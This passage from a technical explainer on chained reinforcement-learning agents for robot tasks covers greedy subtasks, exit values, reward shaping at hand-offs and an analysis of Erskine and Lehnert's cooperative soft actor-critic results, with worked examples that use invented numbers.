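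Earlier hand-offs need checking because a failure may appear later than the subtask that caused it. A robot that picks up a knife by the blade can still carry it to the cake, so the carrying agent's success rate may look normal and only the cutting agent's will drop.

Retraining the successor can also fail because the training went badly, even when the exit states are workable. To check, the designer can ask a person to operate the robot from the same states. If the person succeeds, the successor needs better training.

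The standalone rate is only as informative as the start states behind it. Wan and colleagues trained a robot hand to screw in a light bulb, and deliberately varied the start and end states of each skill in simulation. The resulting system succeeded in 74% of simulated trials and 10 of 20 real ones. Without the variation, it succeeded in 91% of simulated trials but only 4 of 20 real ones. (Differences between simulation and reality may account for part of this, as well as the hand-offs.)

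Curated start states are especially important when the successor has trained on its predecessor's exits. Nouri and colleagues report in-chain success rates of 0.956 for Reach, 0.912 for Grasp and 0.985 for Lift, which multiply to the chain's 86%. All three are within 0.03 of the standalone rates, which the researchers take as a sign that the hand-offs reduce success only slightly. But because Grasp trained on Reach's exit states, both of Grasp's rates could be equally lower if Reach tends to leave the gripper in a poor position. The close match is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar starts aren't a problem, but it does little to rule out greed. Testing for greed would require starting Grasp from better positions than Reach provides and seeing whether it succeeds more often.

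Averages can also hide faults. Nouri and colleagues trained the chain 15 times, and the two worst results had different causes. In one, Reach succeeded only 73% of the time, and in the other, Grasp succeeded only 70% of the time.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a cake-cutting robot has three agents, Grasp, Carry and Cut. Their standalone success rates are 95%, 97% and 90%, so the chain should succeed in about 83% of runs if the hand-offs do no harm. In 1,000 runs of the chain, the robot grasps the knife 950 times, brings it over the cake 912 times and cuts the cake 456 times. The in-chain success rates, each measured over the runs that reach that agent, are therefore 95%, 96% and 50%.

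Cut has the largest drop, from 0.90 to 0.50. The designer first confirms from videos that the grasps and carries are real, and then makes one change at a time:

| Change | Grasp | Carry | Cut | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 46% |
| Curated state before Cut | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Curated grip before Carry | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 82% |
| Cut retrained on actual exit states | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 57% |
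| Grasp changed to take only the handle | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Grasp changed and Cut retrained | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 82% |

Putting the knife in a well-chosen position just before Cut makes the chain work again, which shows that Cut can do its job from a good start. Correcting the grip before Carry works almost as well, so Carry is not spoiling the knife's position and the problem must come from Grasp.

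Retraining Cut helps only a little. The designer looks through the saved states and finds that in 31% of them the robot is holding the knife by the blade, so Cut can never succeed. In the other 69%, the robot holds the handle, but often at an angle that Cut had not practised. Retraining raises Cut's success rate when the robot holds the handle from about 0.72 to 0.90, which gives an overall rate of 0.69 × 0.90 = 0.62.

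The chain thus has two faults, a greedy grasp and an unfamiliar start, and fixing only one leaves it well short of 82%. If the designer had stopped after retraining Cut, they might have concluded from the improvement from 46% to 57% that more of the same training would be enough.

### Why more training can make a greedy chain worse

As in Dietterich's maze, a partly trained agent sometimes takes the better exit by chance, and it loses this advantage as it improves. Suppose a room has two doors and the nearer one leads to a dead end. Early in training, the agent gets out in 80% of its attempts, using each door equally often. If its successor succeeds in 90% of the runs that come through the farther door, the chain succeeds 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 36% of the time (these numbers are also invented).

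With more training, the agent always gets out, but it has learned that the nearer door is quicker and takes it 95% of the time. The chain's success rate falls to 1 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The agent's own success rate has meanwhile risen from 80% to 100%, so anyone who watches only that number will think training is going well. Erskine and Lehnert explain the decline of the greedy agents in their two-room maze this way.

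The successor's performance can suffer as well. If both agents train together, the successor practises from the states in which its predecessor currently finishes. As more of these become dead ends, the successor has fewer successful attempts to learn from. If the successor finishes training first, the predecessor may keep changing and begin to leave it in states it has never encountered. Stopping the predecessor's training early would avoid some of these problems, but would also leave that agent less reliable at its own subtask.

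More training can improve a chain of subtasks. *π_RL* (2025) describes further training of vision-language-action models on unbroken sequences of five CALVIN subtasks, with a reward of 1 for each success. The share of sequences in which the robot completed all five rose from 61.3% to 87.0%. The robot practised each subtask from the states its own earlier actions produced. Because the episode continued after each success, an early action could also gain or lose credit for what happened in later subtasks.

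## The value of the state an agent leaves behind

A greedy agent's objective leaves out the exit value, which is the return that later agents can expect from the state it leaves behind. Dietterich gives an example in which a taxi is one square from its passenger, who wants to go to a square seven moves away. Every action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, so that subtask is worth −2. The ride then takes seven moves and one drop-off, so the exit value is 20 − 8 = 12 and the whole task is worth −2 + 12 = 10. The objective of an agent trained only to fetch the passenger includes the −2 but not the 12.

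### The correct objective for one agent

Suppose agent n starts in state s, finishes after T steps and leaves its successor in state s_T. Let r_t be the reward at step t of the subtask and Vₙ₊₁(s_T) the exit value. The agent should maximise

$$J_n(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V_{n+1}(s_T) \,\right]$$

The sum is the local return, the only part a greedy agent maximises. The factor γ^T appears because the rest of the chain starts T steps later.

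If every agent maximises this objective, the chain is hierarchically optimal. The proof works backwards from the last agent. Let Wₙ(s) be the highest return that agents n to N, acting in order from state s, can earn under any policies. Nothing follows agent N, so its exit value is zero and its objective is its local return. A policy that maximises agent N's local return therefore earns W_N.

Now suppose that agents n + 1 to N already earn Wₙ₊₁ from every state. Take any set of policies ρ for agents n to N. For their return from s,

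$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V^{\rho}_{n+1}(s_T)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\rho_n}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T W_{n+1}(s_T)\right] \le V_n(s)$$

The first inequality holds because no policies can earn more than Wₙ₊₁ from the exit state. The second holds because agent n's policy maximises the middle expression, whose maximum is Vₙ(s). So no set of policies can earn more than Vₙ(s), and Vₙ = Wₙ. Repeating the argument for each earlier agent gives V₁ = W₁.

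An agent thus needs only one number for each exit state, however long the chain is, but that number has to account for all the later stages. If it counted only the next agent's local return, it would be the same for a knife held by the blade as for one held by the handle, because the next agent can carry either just as easily.

The proof rests on four premises:

1. The local rewards add up to the overall reward. Designers often break this premise by adding bonuses that make a stage easier to learn, such as a reward for lining up a gripper. The agent may then give up some of the exit value to collect a bonus that nobody wanted for its own sake.
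2. The subtasks come in a fixed order. If they can recur, there is no last agent from which to start the proof.
3. The exit value is accurate at every exit the agent might choose, including those it ends up avoiding. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the chain loses at most 2ε per hand-off. (A later section deals with errors in learned estimates.)
4. The successors have themselves learned the best policies. If they haven't, agent n can still choose the best exit for the successors it has, but a different exit might be better once they improve.

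### Dividing up the value of an action

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) wanted agents to ignore irrelevant facts without giving up hierarchical optimality. A programmer writes a partial program that leaves some choices open, and the agent learns how to make them. Their method uses the split introduced earlier with the two-room maze, which divides reward into what the agent receives during the chosen action (Q_r), from then until the current subroutine ends (Q_c), and after that (Q_e).

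What the three parts cover depends on where in the program the choice occurs. Marthi and colleagues use a program in which a taxi repeatedly chooses a waiting passenger, fetches them and delivers them:

| Part | Choosing a turn on the way to a passenger | Choosing which passenger to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Q_r | one move | fetching the passenger |
| Q_c | the rest of the drive to the passenger | delivering the passenger |
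| Q_e | the pickup, the ride and all later passengers | all later passengers |

Q_r and Q_c depend on a few local facts, such as the taxi's position and its target. Q_e can depend on almost anything that affects future rewards, so it is the hardest part to learn. Marthi and colleagues avoid storing it. Their agent learns the exit distribution, Pₑ(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the subroutine will end in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. It then calculates

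$$Q_e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_e(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{\text{parent}}(s')$$

where V_parent(s′) is the value of the exit state to the parent, the subroutine that made the call.

When the parent calls the child, it passes down its value for each state in which the child could finish. Suppose there are two such states, worth 12 and 5, and a certain action leads to the first with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.2. For that action, Q_e is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6. The child adds Q_r and Q_c to Q_e for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. If the child calls a subroutine of its own, it passes down values calculated the same way, so consequences at the top level affect choices at the lowest. The program needs to pass down these values only once per call, not at every step.

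Agents can learn the exit distribution much as a critic learns values. When the agent moves from one state to another within a subroutine, the algorithm shifts the exit probabilities for the first state towards those for the second. When the subroutine ends, it shifts the probabilities for the last state before the exit towards the exit that occurred.

In a chain, the parent is the top-level task, and its value for an exit state equals the exit value. Dietterich's MAXQ also stores this value at the top level. In the example above, it stores 12 at the root task as the value still to come once the passenger is in the taxi, but it does not use that number to train the fetching subtask.

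Marthi and colleagues' taxi experiment included two learners that took exit values into account, as well as the one that ignored them. One learned Q_e directly, and the other learned the exit distribution and calculated Q_e from it. Over ten runs of a task with 15,552 states, the one that learned the exit distribution did slightly better on average. This surprised the researchers, because neither learner used a simplified description of the exits.

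The learner that ignored exit values favoured generous passengers bound for remote places, and an invented example illustrates why. Suppose a generous passenger's ride brings in a net 4 but leaves the taxi in a corner, from which future rides will cost 3 more than from the centre. Another passenger's ride brings in a net 3 and ends in the centre. The learner compares 4 with 3 and takes the generous passenger, but it should subtract the extra future cost from the 4 and compare 1 with 3.

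### When an agent can ignore the exit value

If some part of an action's value is the same for every available action, removing it cannot change which action is best. When the agent's actions don't affect the exit distribution, Pₑ(s′ | s, a) is the same for every a, and so is Q_e. The agent can then choose by Q_r + Q_c alone, without knowing the value of any exit.

The simplest case is a subtask with only one possible exit state, such as driving the taxi to a given square and leaving everything else unchanged.

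Marthi and colleagues expect subtasks with a unique exit to be rare in practice. Even for driving to a given square, adding a fuel gauge breaks the condition, because different routes can leave different amounts in the tank. Suppose the taxi can reach a passenger by a steep road, which takes 6 moves and burns 9 units of fuel, or a flat road, which takes 7 moves and burns 7. The passenger's ride then takes 3 moves and 3 units. A taxi with too little fuel for the ride must first make a detour of 5 moves to fill up. (These numbers are invented too.)

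If the taxi starts with 10 units, the steep road leaves it with 1, so it has to refuel and needs 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 moves. The flat road leaves it with 3 units, which is just enough, so it needs 7 + 3 = 10. If the taxi starts with 20 units, it won't need to refuel either way, and the steep road is better because it takes 9 moves instead of 10. The driving agent now has to read the gauge and know something about the next ride, neither of which mattered before.

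The condition is sufficient but not necessary for greed to be harmless. If every move burned one unit of fuel, the shortest route would also leave the most fuel, so a greedy driver would still choose correctly.

Failure also counts as an exit. In another version of the taxi task, Marthi and colleagues add cliffs that end the episode if the taxi slips onto one. Suppose a stingy passenger in the plains brings in 5, while a generous one in the mountains brings in 8 but carries a 10% risk of a fall before the taxi earns anything. If the taxi can expect to earn V from later passengers, the safe choice is worth 5 + V and the risky one 0.9 × (8 + V), leaving aside any penalty for the fall itself. The safe choice is better whenever V is more than 22. The taxi therefore needs to know V, even if every successful ride leaves it in the same state.

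This matters for robots because most of their subtasks can fail. A grasping agent with only one successful exit state might still be greedy, by using a quick grasp that drops the knife more often. The designer would have to make the local penalty for dropping the knife reflect the value of the rest of the task.

Discounting adds another complication, which Marthi and colleagues avoid by leaving it out. Suppose the only exit state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The agent can reach it in two steps with no local reward, or take five steps and collect local rewards worth 1.5 on the way. A greedy agent takes the longer route. But that route delays everything that follows, so it is worth only 1.5 + 0.59 × 10 = 7.4, while the shorter one is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With discounting, an agent can safely ignore the exit value only if its choices affect neither the exit state nor the time of arrival, or if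 its local reward already makes it finish at the right speed.

Time can matter even without discounting. Marthi and colleagues also tested a taxi task in which the traffic changed at every step and tended to get worse, and tolls rose with the square of the traffic. The length of a ride therefore affected the traffic the taxi faced afterwards. A learner that predicted the traffic at the end of each ride learned slowly. Another learner predicted only when and where a ride would end, and the parent averaged over the traffic likely at that time. It learned much faster, even though it also took the exit value into account.

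### Learning every level at once

A different set of conditions appears in work on systems that learn a high-level controller and its subtask policies at the same time. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* that the controller's problem keeps changing while the subtask policies are still learning, and ask when progress on the subtasks will also bring progress for the controller.

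Let Uᵖ be the local return of a subtask policy p, Yᵖ the overall reward it collects during the subtask, and Eᵖ the distribution of its exit states. Let p\* be the best policy for the subtask. From every starting state, Jonsson and colleagues require that

$$\lVert E^{p} - E^{p^*} \rVert_1 \le 2\,(U^{p^*} - U^{p}) \quad\text{and}\quad |Y^{p} - Y^{p^*}| \le U^{p^*} - U^{p}$$

The left side of the first condition adds up how much the two policies differ in their probability of ending in each exit state. It is 0 if the policies have the same exit distribution and 2 if they have no exit states in common. Together, the conditions require a policy with nearly the best local return to have nearly the same exit distribution and overall reward as the best policy.

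Jonsson and colleagues give three examples that break these conditions. In the first, a subtask has two exits with local rewards of 1 and 0.99. A policy that always uses the second exit loses only 0.01 of local return, but never ends at the exit the best policy uses. The left side of the first condition is 2 and the right side is 0.02.

The second example has only one successful exit, but the agent sometimes fails to reach it. Suppose the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and another succeeds 79%. When it can no longer succeed, the second policy moves in a different direction, so the two policies' failures end in different places. The left side is then 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.42, while the right side is again 0.02. In the third example, the local and overall rewards come from different states along the way, so two policies can be equally good for the subtask but collect different amounts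 of overall reward.

If the agent cannot affect the exit distribution, as in Marthi and colleagues' condition, the left side of the first inequality is zero, so the inequality always holds. The reverse is not true, because greed can still do harm when Jonsson and colleagues' conditions are met. Suppose the overall reward comes only from cutting the cake, but a badly written local reward gives 1 for holding a knife by the blade in a certain position, which the robot can always reach, and 0 for everything else. A policy that reaches the position with probability q loses 1 − q of local return, and its exit distribution differs from the best policy's by 2(1 − q), so it meets both conditions. Yet the better the agent learns this subtask, the less often the robot can cut the cake.

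The conditions differ because they have different purposes. Jonsson and colleagues want to find the best controller for subtask policies that are each optimal for their own local reward, so their conditions ensure that this target is well defined and that partial progress counts towards it. These conditions rule out ties between exits, like the equally near doors in Dietterich's maze, but still allow local rewards that clearly favour the wrong exit.

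Under these conditions, the researchers prove an upper bound on the number of episodes their algorithm needs. The bound does not depend directly on the number of high-level states, such as rooms in a building. In all the examples they know of that meet the conditions, the best policy for each subtask finishes in a single state with probability 1. They leave open whether efficient learning of this kind is possible only for such subtasks.

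### Shaping rewards at the hand-off

Designers often add extra rewards during training to guide an agent, which is known as reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* identifies a kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each step from s to s′ adds the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

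The paper also proves that adding any other kind of reward may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

Most of these extra rewards cancel. Over two steps, they come to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which is just γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. In a discounted task that never ends, the other term goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, designers normally set the potential of the final states to zero. Either way, the agent cannot increase its total shaping reward, though the shaping can still make learning easier.

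But if a subtask stops at a hand-off, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and acts as a pseudo-reward for the exit state. Setting Φ(s_T) = Vₙ₊₁(s_T) at every exit gives the agent the correct objective, apart from the constant Φ(s₀), so it no longer puts its local reward ahead of the overall goal.

If the potential is zero at every exit, the greedy policy does not change. This happens when a designer treats each subtask as a complete task and follows the usual rule of setting the potential to zero at final states. It also happens when the potential measures progress within the subtask, such as minus the distance to the nearest door, because that distance is zero at every door.

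A potential that seems sensible can also correct the agent in some states and mislead it in others. In the example with the two roads, a designer might use the amount of fuel left as the potential of the exit state. The table compares three potentials, without discounting. Each pair of figures gives the shaped return for the steep road and then the flat road, leaving out Φ(s₀):

| Potential at the exit | Starting with 10 units | Starting with 20 units |
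|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6, −7: steep | −6, −7: steep |
| Fuel left | −5, −4: flat | 5, 6: flat |
| Exit value | −14, −10: flat | −9, −10: steep |

The taxi should take the flat road when it starts with 10 units of fuel and the steep road when it starts with 20. Only the exit value leads to the right choice in both cases. Judging the end state by the fuel left makes the taxi save fuel even when it has plenty.

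Only the differences in potential between exits matter here, so adding 100 to every exit's potential would not change the agent's choices. With discounting, the agent would receive an extra γ^T × 100, which would give it a reason to finish sooner.

If the next agent uses the same potential, its shaping begins with the term −Φ(s_T), which cancels the first agent's bonus in the overall return. The next agent cannot affect this term, so the term does not change its behaviour. The designer can therefore correct each agent without changing the overall return used to judge the chain.

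### Finding exit values while the successors are still learning

Finding the exit values requires knowing how well the successors will do, but the successors are usually still learning. Following the proof, one could train the last agent first and work backwards, so that each agent's successors had finished learning. But nobody yet knows which states the earlier agents will leave, so the last agent has to practise from every state it might plausibly receive. If subtasks can recur, as they do for a taxi that keeps serving passengers, there is no last agent to train first.

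Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, resolve the circular dependency with the repeated guesses described earlier. Their planning method works from a model of the environment rather than by trial and error. The designer can divide the states into regions in any way, and the method revises its guesses each time it has solved every region.

In a made-up example, three agents act one after another, and every move carries a penalty of 1. The first agent can finish in state a after 1 move or in b after 3. From a, the second agent can reach c in 1 move or d in 2. From b, it needs 6 moves to reach c or 5 to reach d. The third agent needs 10 moves from c and 1 from d. All the guesses start at zero.

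| Round | Value used for a | Value used for b | Route taken | Total moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a, then c | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 |
| 2 | −11 | −6 | b, then d | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 | a, then d | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

In round 1, all three agents are greedy. The first agent gives up a in round 2 because the second agent had been going from a to c, which made a look worse than b. But in the same round, the second agent learns to go from a to d instead. This raises the value of a from −11 to −3, so the first agent correctly returns to a in round 3.

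In a chain with a fixed order, the last agent's policy is correct after one round, the last two are correct after two rounds, and so on, so the method needs at most N rounds for N agents. Solving every subtask in every round could mean computing N² solutions, compared with N if the designer works backwards. There is no such simple limit when regions lead back to one another. Dean and Lin show that the time and storage needed depend on how the designer divides up the states.

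Dietterich mentions two ways to avoid repeatedly revising the exit values. Parr's method prepares policies for a set of possible pseudo-rewards, chosen so that some combination of the policies comes as close as desired to hierarchical optimality. It is inefficient because it has to solve a series of large optimisation problems. In the other method, the programmer writes a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards, and the parent learns which copy to call. In a maze, one copy might favour the upper door and another the lower door. This takes little work if there are only a few sensible exits, but it needs a parent that can choose between copies, which a fixed chain doesn't have.

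The three-agent example also depends on the second agent finding its best route from both a and b in every round. An agent that learns by trial and error usually practises only from the states it receives. Once the first agent switches to b, the second gets no more practice from a and doesn't discover the better route through d. The value of a stays at −11, so the first agent never goes back to a, and the chain settles on 9 moves when 4 would have been enough. A designer can prevent this by still starting the second agent from a occasionally after the first agent has stopped finishing there.

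## Training an agent on its successor's critic

Erskine and Lehnert's method, Cooperative Consecutive Policies, trains all the agents in a chain at the same time. Each policy maximises a mixture of its own critic and the next agent's. The next agent's critic provides a rough estimate of an exit state's value even while the agents are still learning, so the designer doesn't have to finish training the last agent first or supply a value for every exit.

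The method changes only the training updates, so it can be added to any actor-critic algorithm. Erskine and Lehnert added it to soft actor-critic and called the result Cooperative Soft Actor Critic.

### How the agents learn

Each agent has a policy, a critic and a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. While agent n acts, the algorithm records each transition in agent n's buffer, with all N local rewards rather than only agent n's.

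Training then repeats four steps for each agent n:

1. Draw a random batch of transitions from agent n's buffer (256 of them in the experiments).
2. Update both critic n and critic n + 1 on this batch.
3. Let policy n choose a new action for each state in the batch, and rate these actions with both critics.
4. Rescale each critic's ratings, mix them, and adjust policy n towards actions with a higher mixed score.

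In step 2, the target for critic j, where j is n or n + 1, is

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma\left[\,Q_j(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi_n(a' \mid s')\,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi_n(s')$$

This is the ordinary critic target plus soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, and α controls the size of that bonus. If the episode ends at this step, the target is r_j. The action a′ comes from policy n because agent n keeps acting until the hand-off. As printed, the algorithm also uses policy n for the first action after the hand-off, although agent n + 1 takes that action.

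Critic n + 1 needs the predecessor's data because it has to rate actions in the predecessor's subtask. If it were trained only on the second room of a maze, its values for actions in the first would be guesses. Its reward is zero until its subtask begins, so the values it learns in the first room come entirely from rewards after the hand-off.

Step 4 uses the formula

$$C_n(s,a) = \eta\, \hat{Q}_n(s,a) + (1-\eta)\, \hat{Q}_{n+1}(s,a)$$

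where η is the cooperative ratio. At 1 the agent follows only its own critic, and at 0 only its successor's. The hats mark rescaled values. For each critic, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest value in the batch and computes

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

This puts both critics on a scale from about 0 to 1. Without this scaling, the critic with the larger values would dominate the mixture, and the size of each critic's values changes a good deal during training. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce the average of α log πₙ(a | s) − Cₙ(s, a) over the batch.

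The last agent has no successor, so it maximises only its own critic. A chain of N agents therefore has N − 1 cooperative agents.

### A choice between two doors

Suppose the robot is in the first room and can turn towards a near door, which leads to a dead end, or a far door, which leads onwards. Over the current batch, the first critic's values run from 4 to 14 and the second critic's from 0 to 8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

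| Action | First critic | Rescaled | Second critic | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to the near door | 12 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Turn to the far door | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.625 |

The mixed score depends on the ratio:

| Cooperative ratio | Near door | Far door | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | far |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.61 | far |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.60 | near |

The preference switches at a ratio of about 0.71. The robot's actions are continuous speeds, so in practice it doesn't choose between just two options. The algorithm adjusts the policy in many thousands of small steps, each in the direction that raises the score.

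The switching point also depends on the other states in the batch. If the batch includes a state that the second critic values at 20, that critic's rescaled values for the two doors shrink to 0.05 and 0.25. At a ratio of 0.6, the near door now scores 0.50 and the far door 0.46, so the algorithm pushes the policy towards the dead end, even though neither critic's estimate for either door has changed. Larger batches make such swings rarer, and Erskine and Lehnert advise using batches at least as large as theirs so that the mixture works properly.

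They also advise against a discount factor above 0.95, because the method may become unstable when the critics look too far ahead.

### The maze experiments

The mazes are rows of two, three or four rooms. Each room has two doors into the next, and the one that tends to be the quicker way out leads to a dead end. The robot sets its forward and turning speeds, and observes a laser scan and its position in the maze. In each room the local reward rises steadily from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, so it encourages the robot to leave quickly through either door.

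In the 2020 version, Erskine and Lehnert started training runs at random places throughout the maze, but test runs only in the starting area. Every agent therefore practices from positions where its predecessor might never leave it, so a successor can learn the value of an exit that its predecessor neglects.

They compared the cooperative agents with three alternatives: greedy agents, one soft actor-critic agent trained end to end on the sum of the local rewards, and transition policies, an earlier method that trains extra policies to carry the robot from the end of one skill to a good start for the next. The 2022 version used five random seeds, meaning five separate training runs, for each method and task, but only three for transition policies. Nine cooperative ratios were tried, with all the cooperative agents in a chain sharing the same one. Erskine and Lehnert report these success rates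 for the whole task, including a peg-insertion task described below:

| Method | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms | Peg in hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, ratio 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
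| Cooperative, ratio 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Cooperative, ratio 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Greedy agents | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| End-to-end training | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Transition policies | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 | not tested |

In the two-room maze, the greedy agents at first learned about as fast as the cooperative ones. Their success rate then fell as the first agent increasingly took the shorter route, while the cooperative agents' success rate held steady. Erskine and Lehnert also plotted 20 runs of a greedy chain from different starting points in the three-room maze. The robot avoided the dead ends only where going around them was easier anyway.

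With two rooms, end-to-end training matched the cooperative agents' perfect score, but Erskine and Lehnert report that the cooperative method was about four times faster. With three or four rooms, the cooperative agents at their best ratio did better than every alternative.

Transition policies failed because a robot in a dead end is too far from any good starting position for a short corrective movement to bring it back, a problem specific to these mazes. The comparison is also imperfect because this baseline used a different learning algorithm and all three of its runs started from the same set of trained subtask policies.

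### Inserting a peg

In the other experiment, a Panda robot arm has to pick up a peg and push it into a hole. The first agent grasps the peg and the second inserts it. The peg has a thin section, and if the arm holds it there, it can't push the peg all the way in. The first agent's reward grows as the fingers approach the centre of the peg, and the second agent's grows as the peg approaches the hole.

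The cooperative agents fully inserted the peg in 40% of attempts at their best ratio, compared with 13% for the greedy agents and 11% for end-to-end training. Even the best rate is low, which Erskine and Lehnert attribute to the difficulty of contact. A clumsy grasp can push the peg out of the arm's reach, and the attempt then fails.

The two baselines failed in different ways. The single agent learned to grip the peg by its thin section and drag it to the hole as fast as possible. The greedy grasping agent was rewarded for being close to the peg, so it often hovered beside the peg instead of grasping it.

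Under the earlier distinction between kinds of failure, hovering results from a bad local reward rather than greed. The insertion critic corrects this because its values rise when the peg moves towards the hole, and the peg moves only if the robot grasps it. So part of the gain from 13% to 40% may come from giving the first agent a reason to grasp, and only part from teaching it which end to hold. Testing a greedy agent with an extra reward for a firm grasp would separate the two effects. Erskine and Lehnert deliberately kept the rewards simple to show that their method can make up for imperfect ones, and the experiment supports this claim.

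Relying mostly on the successor's critic can also fail. At ratios of 0.1 to 0.3, where the grasping agent mostly follows the insertion critic, the chain succeeded only 11% of the time, the same rate as the single agent. Perhaps the grasping agent also learned to drag the peg by its thin end, since this brings the peg close to the hole quickly.

### How much depends on the ratio

The comparison in the mazes favours the cooperative agents, because it sets the best of nine ratios against one setting of each baseline. With five runs per ratio, that is 45 training runs against five. A designer who simply picked one of the nine ratios at random would, on average, have done no better in the mazes than with greedy agents:

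| Task | Best ratio | Average over nine ratios | Greedy agents | Ratios that beat greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 3 of 9 |
| 3 rooms | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 of 9 |
| 4 rooms | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3 of 9 |
| Peg in hole | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 6 of 9 |

Picking the best of several noisy results also overstates how good it is. Suppose the ratio made no difference in the three-room maze, and each training run had a one-in-five chance of mastering it and otherwise failed completely. With five runs per ratio, the best of nine ratios would average nearly 0.5, and would reach 0.6 or more about 40% of the time. The reported 0.62 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the ratio matters, especially as the neighbouring ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 gave only 0.23 and 0.07.

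The other results are harder to explain by luck. With two rooms, three adjacent ratios all gave a perfect score. With four rooms, the success rate climbed from 0.17 to 0.50 to 0.79 as the ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.9, and for the peg it rose almost steadily across the whole range. The ratio matters, but the best value differs between tasks and is hard to predict. Tuning it on the three-room maze would have led to 0.1, which never succeeded with four rooms. The best ratio for four rooms, 0.9, had a success rate of only 0.06 with two.

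Erskine and Lehnert point out that ratios around 0.5 did badly. They attribute this to the two critics favouring different doors, so that a policy that weights them equally doesn't consistently choose either. That could well happen during training, because when the two doors have nearly equal scores, small changes in the critics or the batch can reverse the preference. A robot that switches target doors from one position to the next may reach neither. But the pattern is less general than they suggest. With four rooms, every ratio below 0.7 failed, and for the peg, the middle ratios did better than the low ones.

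The results also differ oddly between agents with a ratio of 0.9 and fully greedy agents, which would be expected to behave similarly. With two rooms, the success rate was 0.06 at a ratio of 0.9 and 0.54 for greedy agents. With four rooms, it was 0.79 and 0.14, respectively. Rescaling may be partly responsible, because the greedy agents used ordinary soft actor-critic, without rescaled critics. Unless the algorithm readjusts α, rescaling changes the critic's weight relative to the bonus for randomness, so it can affect learning even if no agent cooperates. A fairer control would be a chain with rescaled critics and a ratio of 1 throughout, but the sweep of shared ratios stops at 0.9.

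Erskine and Lehnert also gave the two cooperative agents in the three-room maze different ratios. The best pair, 0.1 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second, succeeded in 78% of runs. They compare this with 54% for the best shared ratio, although their results table gives 62%. They don't explain the difference, but it may come from averaging over different periods of training. In the 2020 version, the shared-ratio results cover the last 50 rounds of training and the separate-ratio results only the last ten.

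A ratio of 1.0 means the second agent ignored its successor, so the best result in this maze came from a chain in which only the first agent cooperated. Perhaps the correct exit from the first room left the robot closer to the correct exit from the second, which made the greedy choice there the right one. The improvement to 78% is evidence for setting each ratio separately, but not for making every agent cooperate.

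The number of training runs grows quickly if each agent's ratio is set separately. A four-room maze has three cooperative agents, so trying nine values for each would make 729 combinations. At five runs per combination, that is 3,645 training runs, each of up to three million steps. In both versions, Erskine and Lehnert suggest that meta-learning, in which a second learning process adjusts the settings of the first, could tune the ratio.

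### What the proof establishes

The 2022 version includes a proof meant to show that mixing rescaled critics is a sound way to choose actions. The proof assumes that the overall reward is the sum of the local rewards, and it starts from the fact that expected returns are additive. If an agent received the reward ηrₙ + (1 − η)rₙ₊₁ at every step, the value of its actions would be ηQₙ + (1 − η)Qₙ₊₁, provided both critics describe the same behaviour.

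The proof then asks when a mixture of rescaled critics leads to the same action as the plain sum Qₙ + Qₙ₊₁. It rescales each critic by its range over the actions available in the present state:

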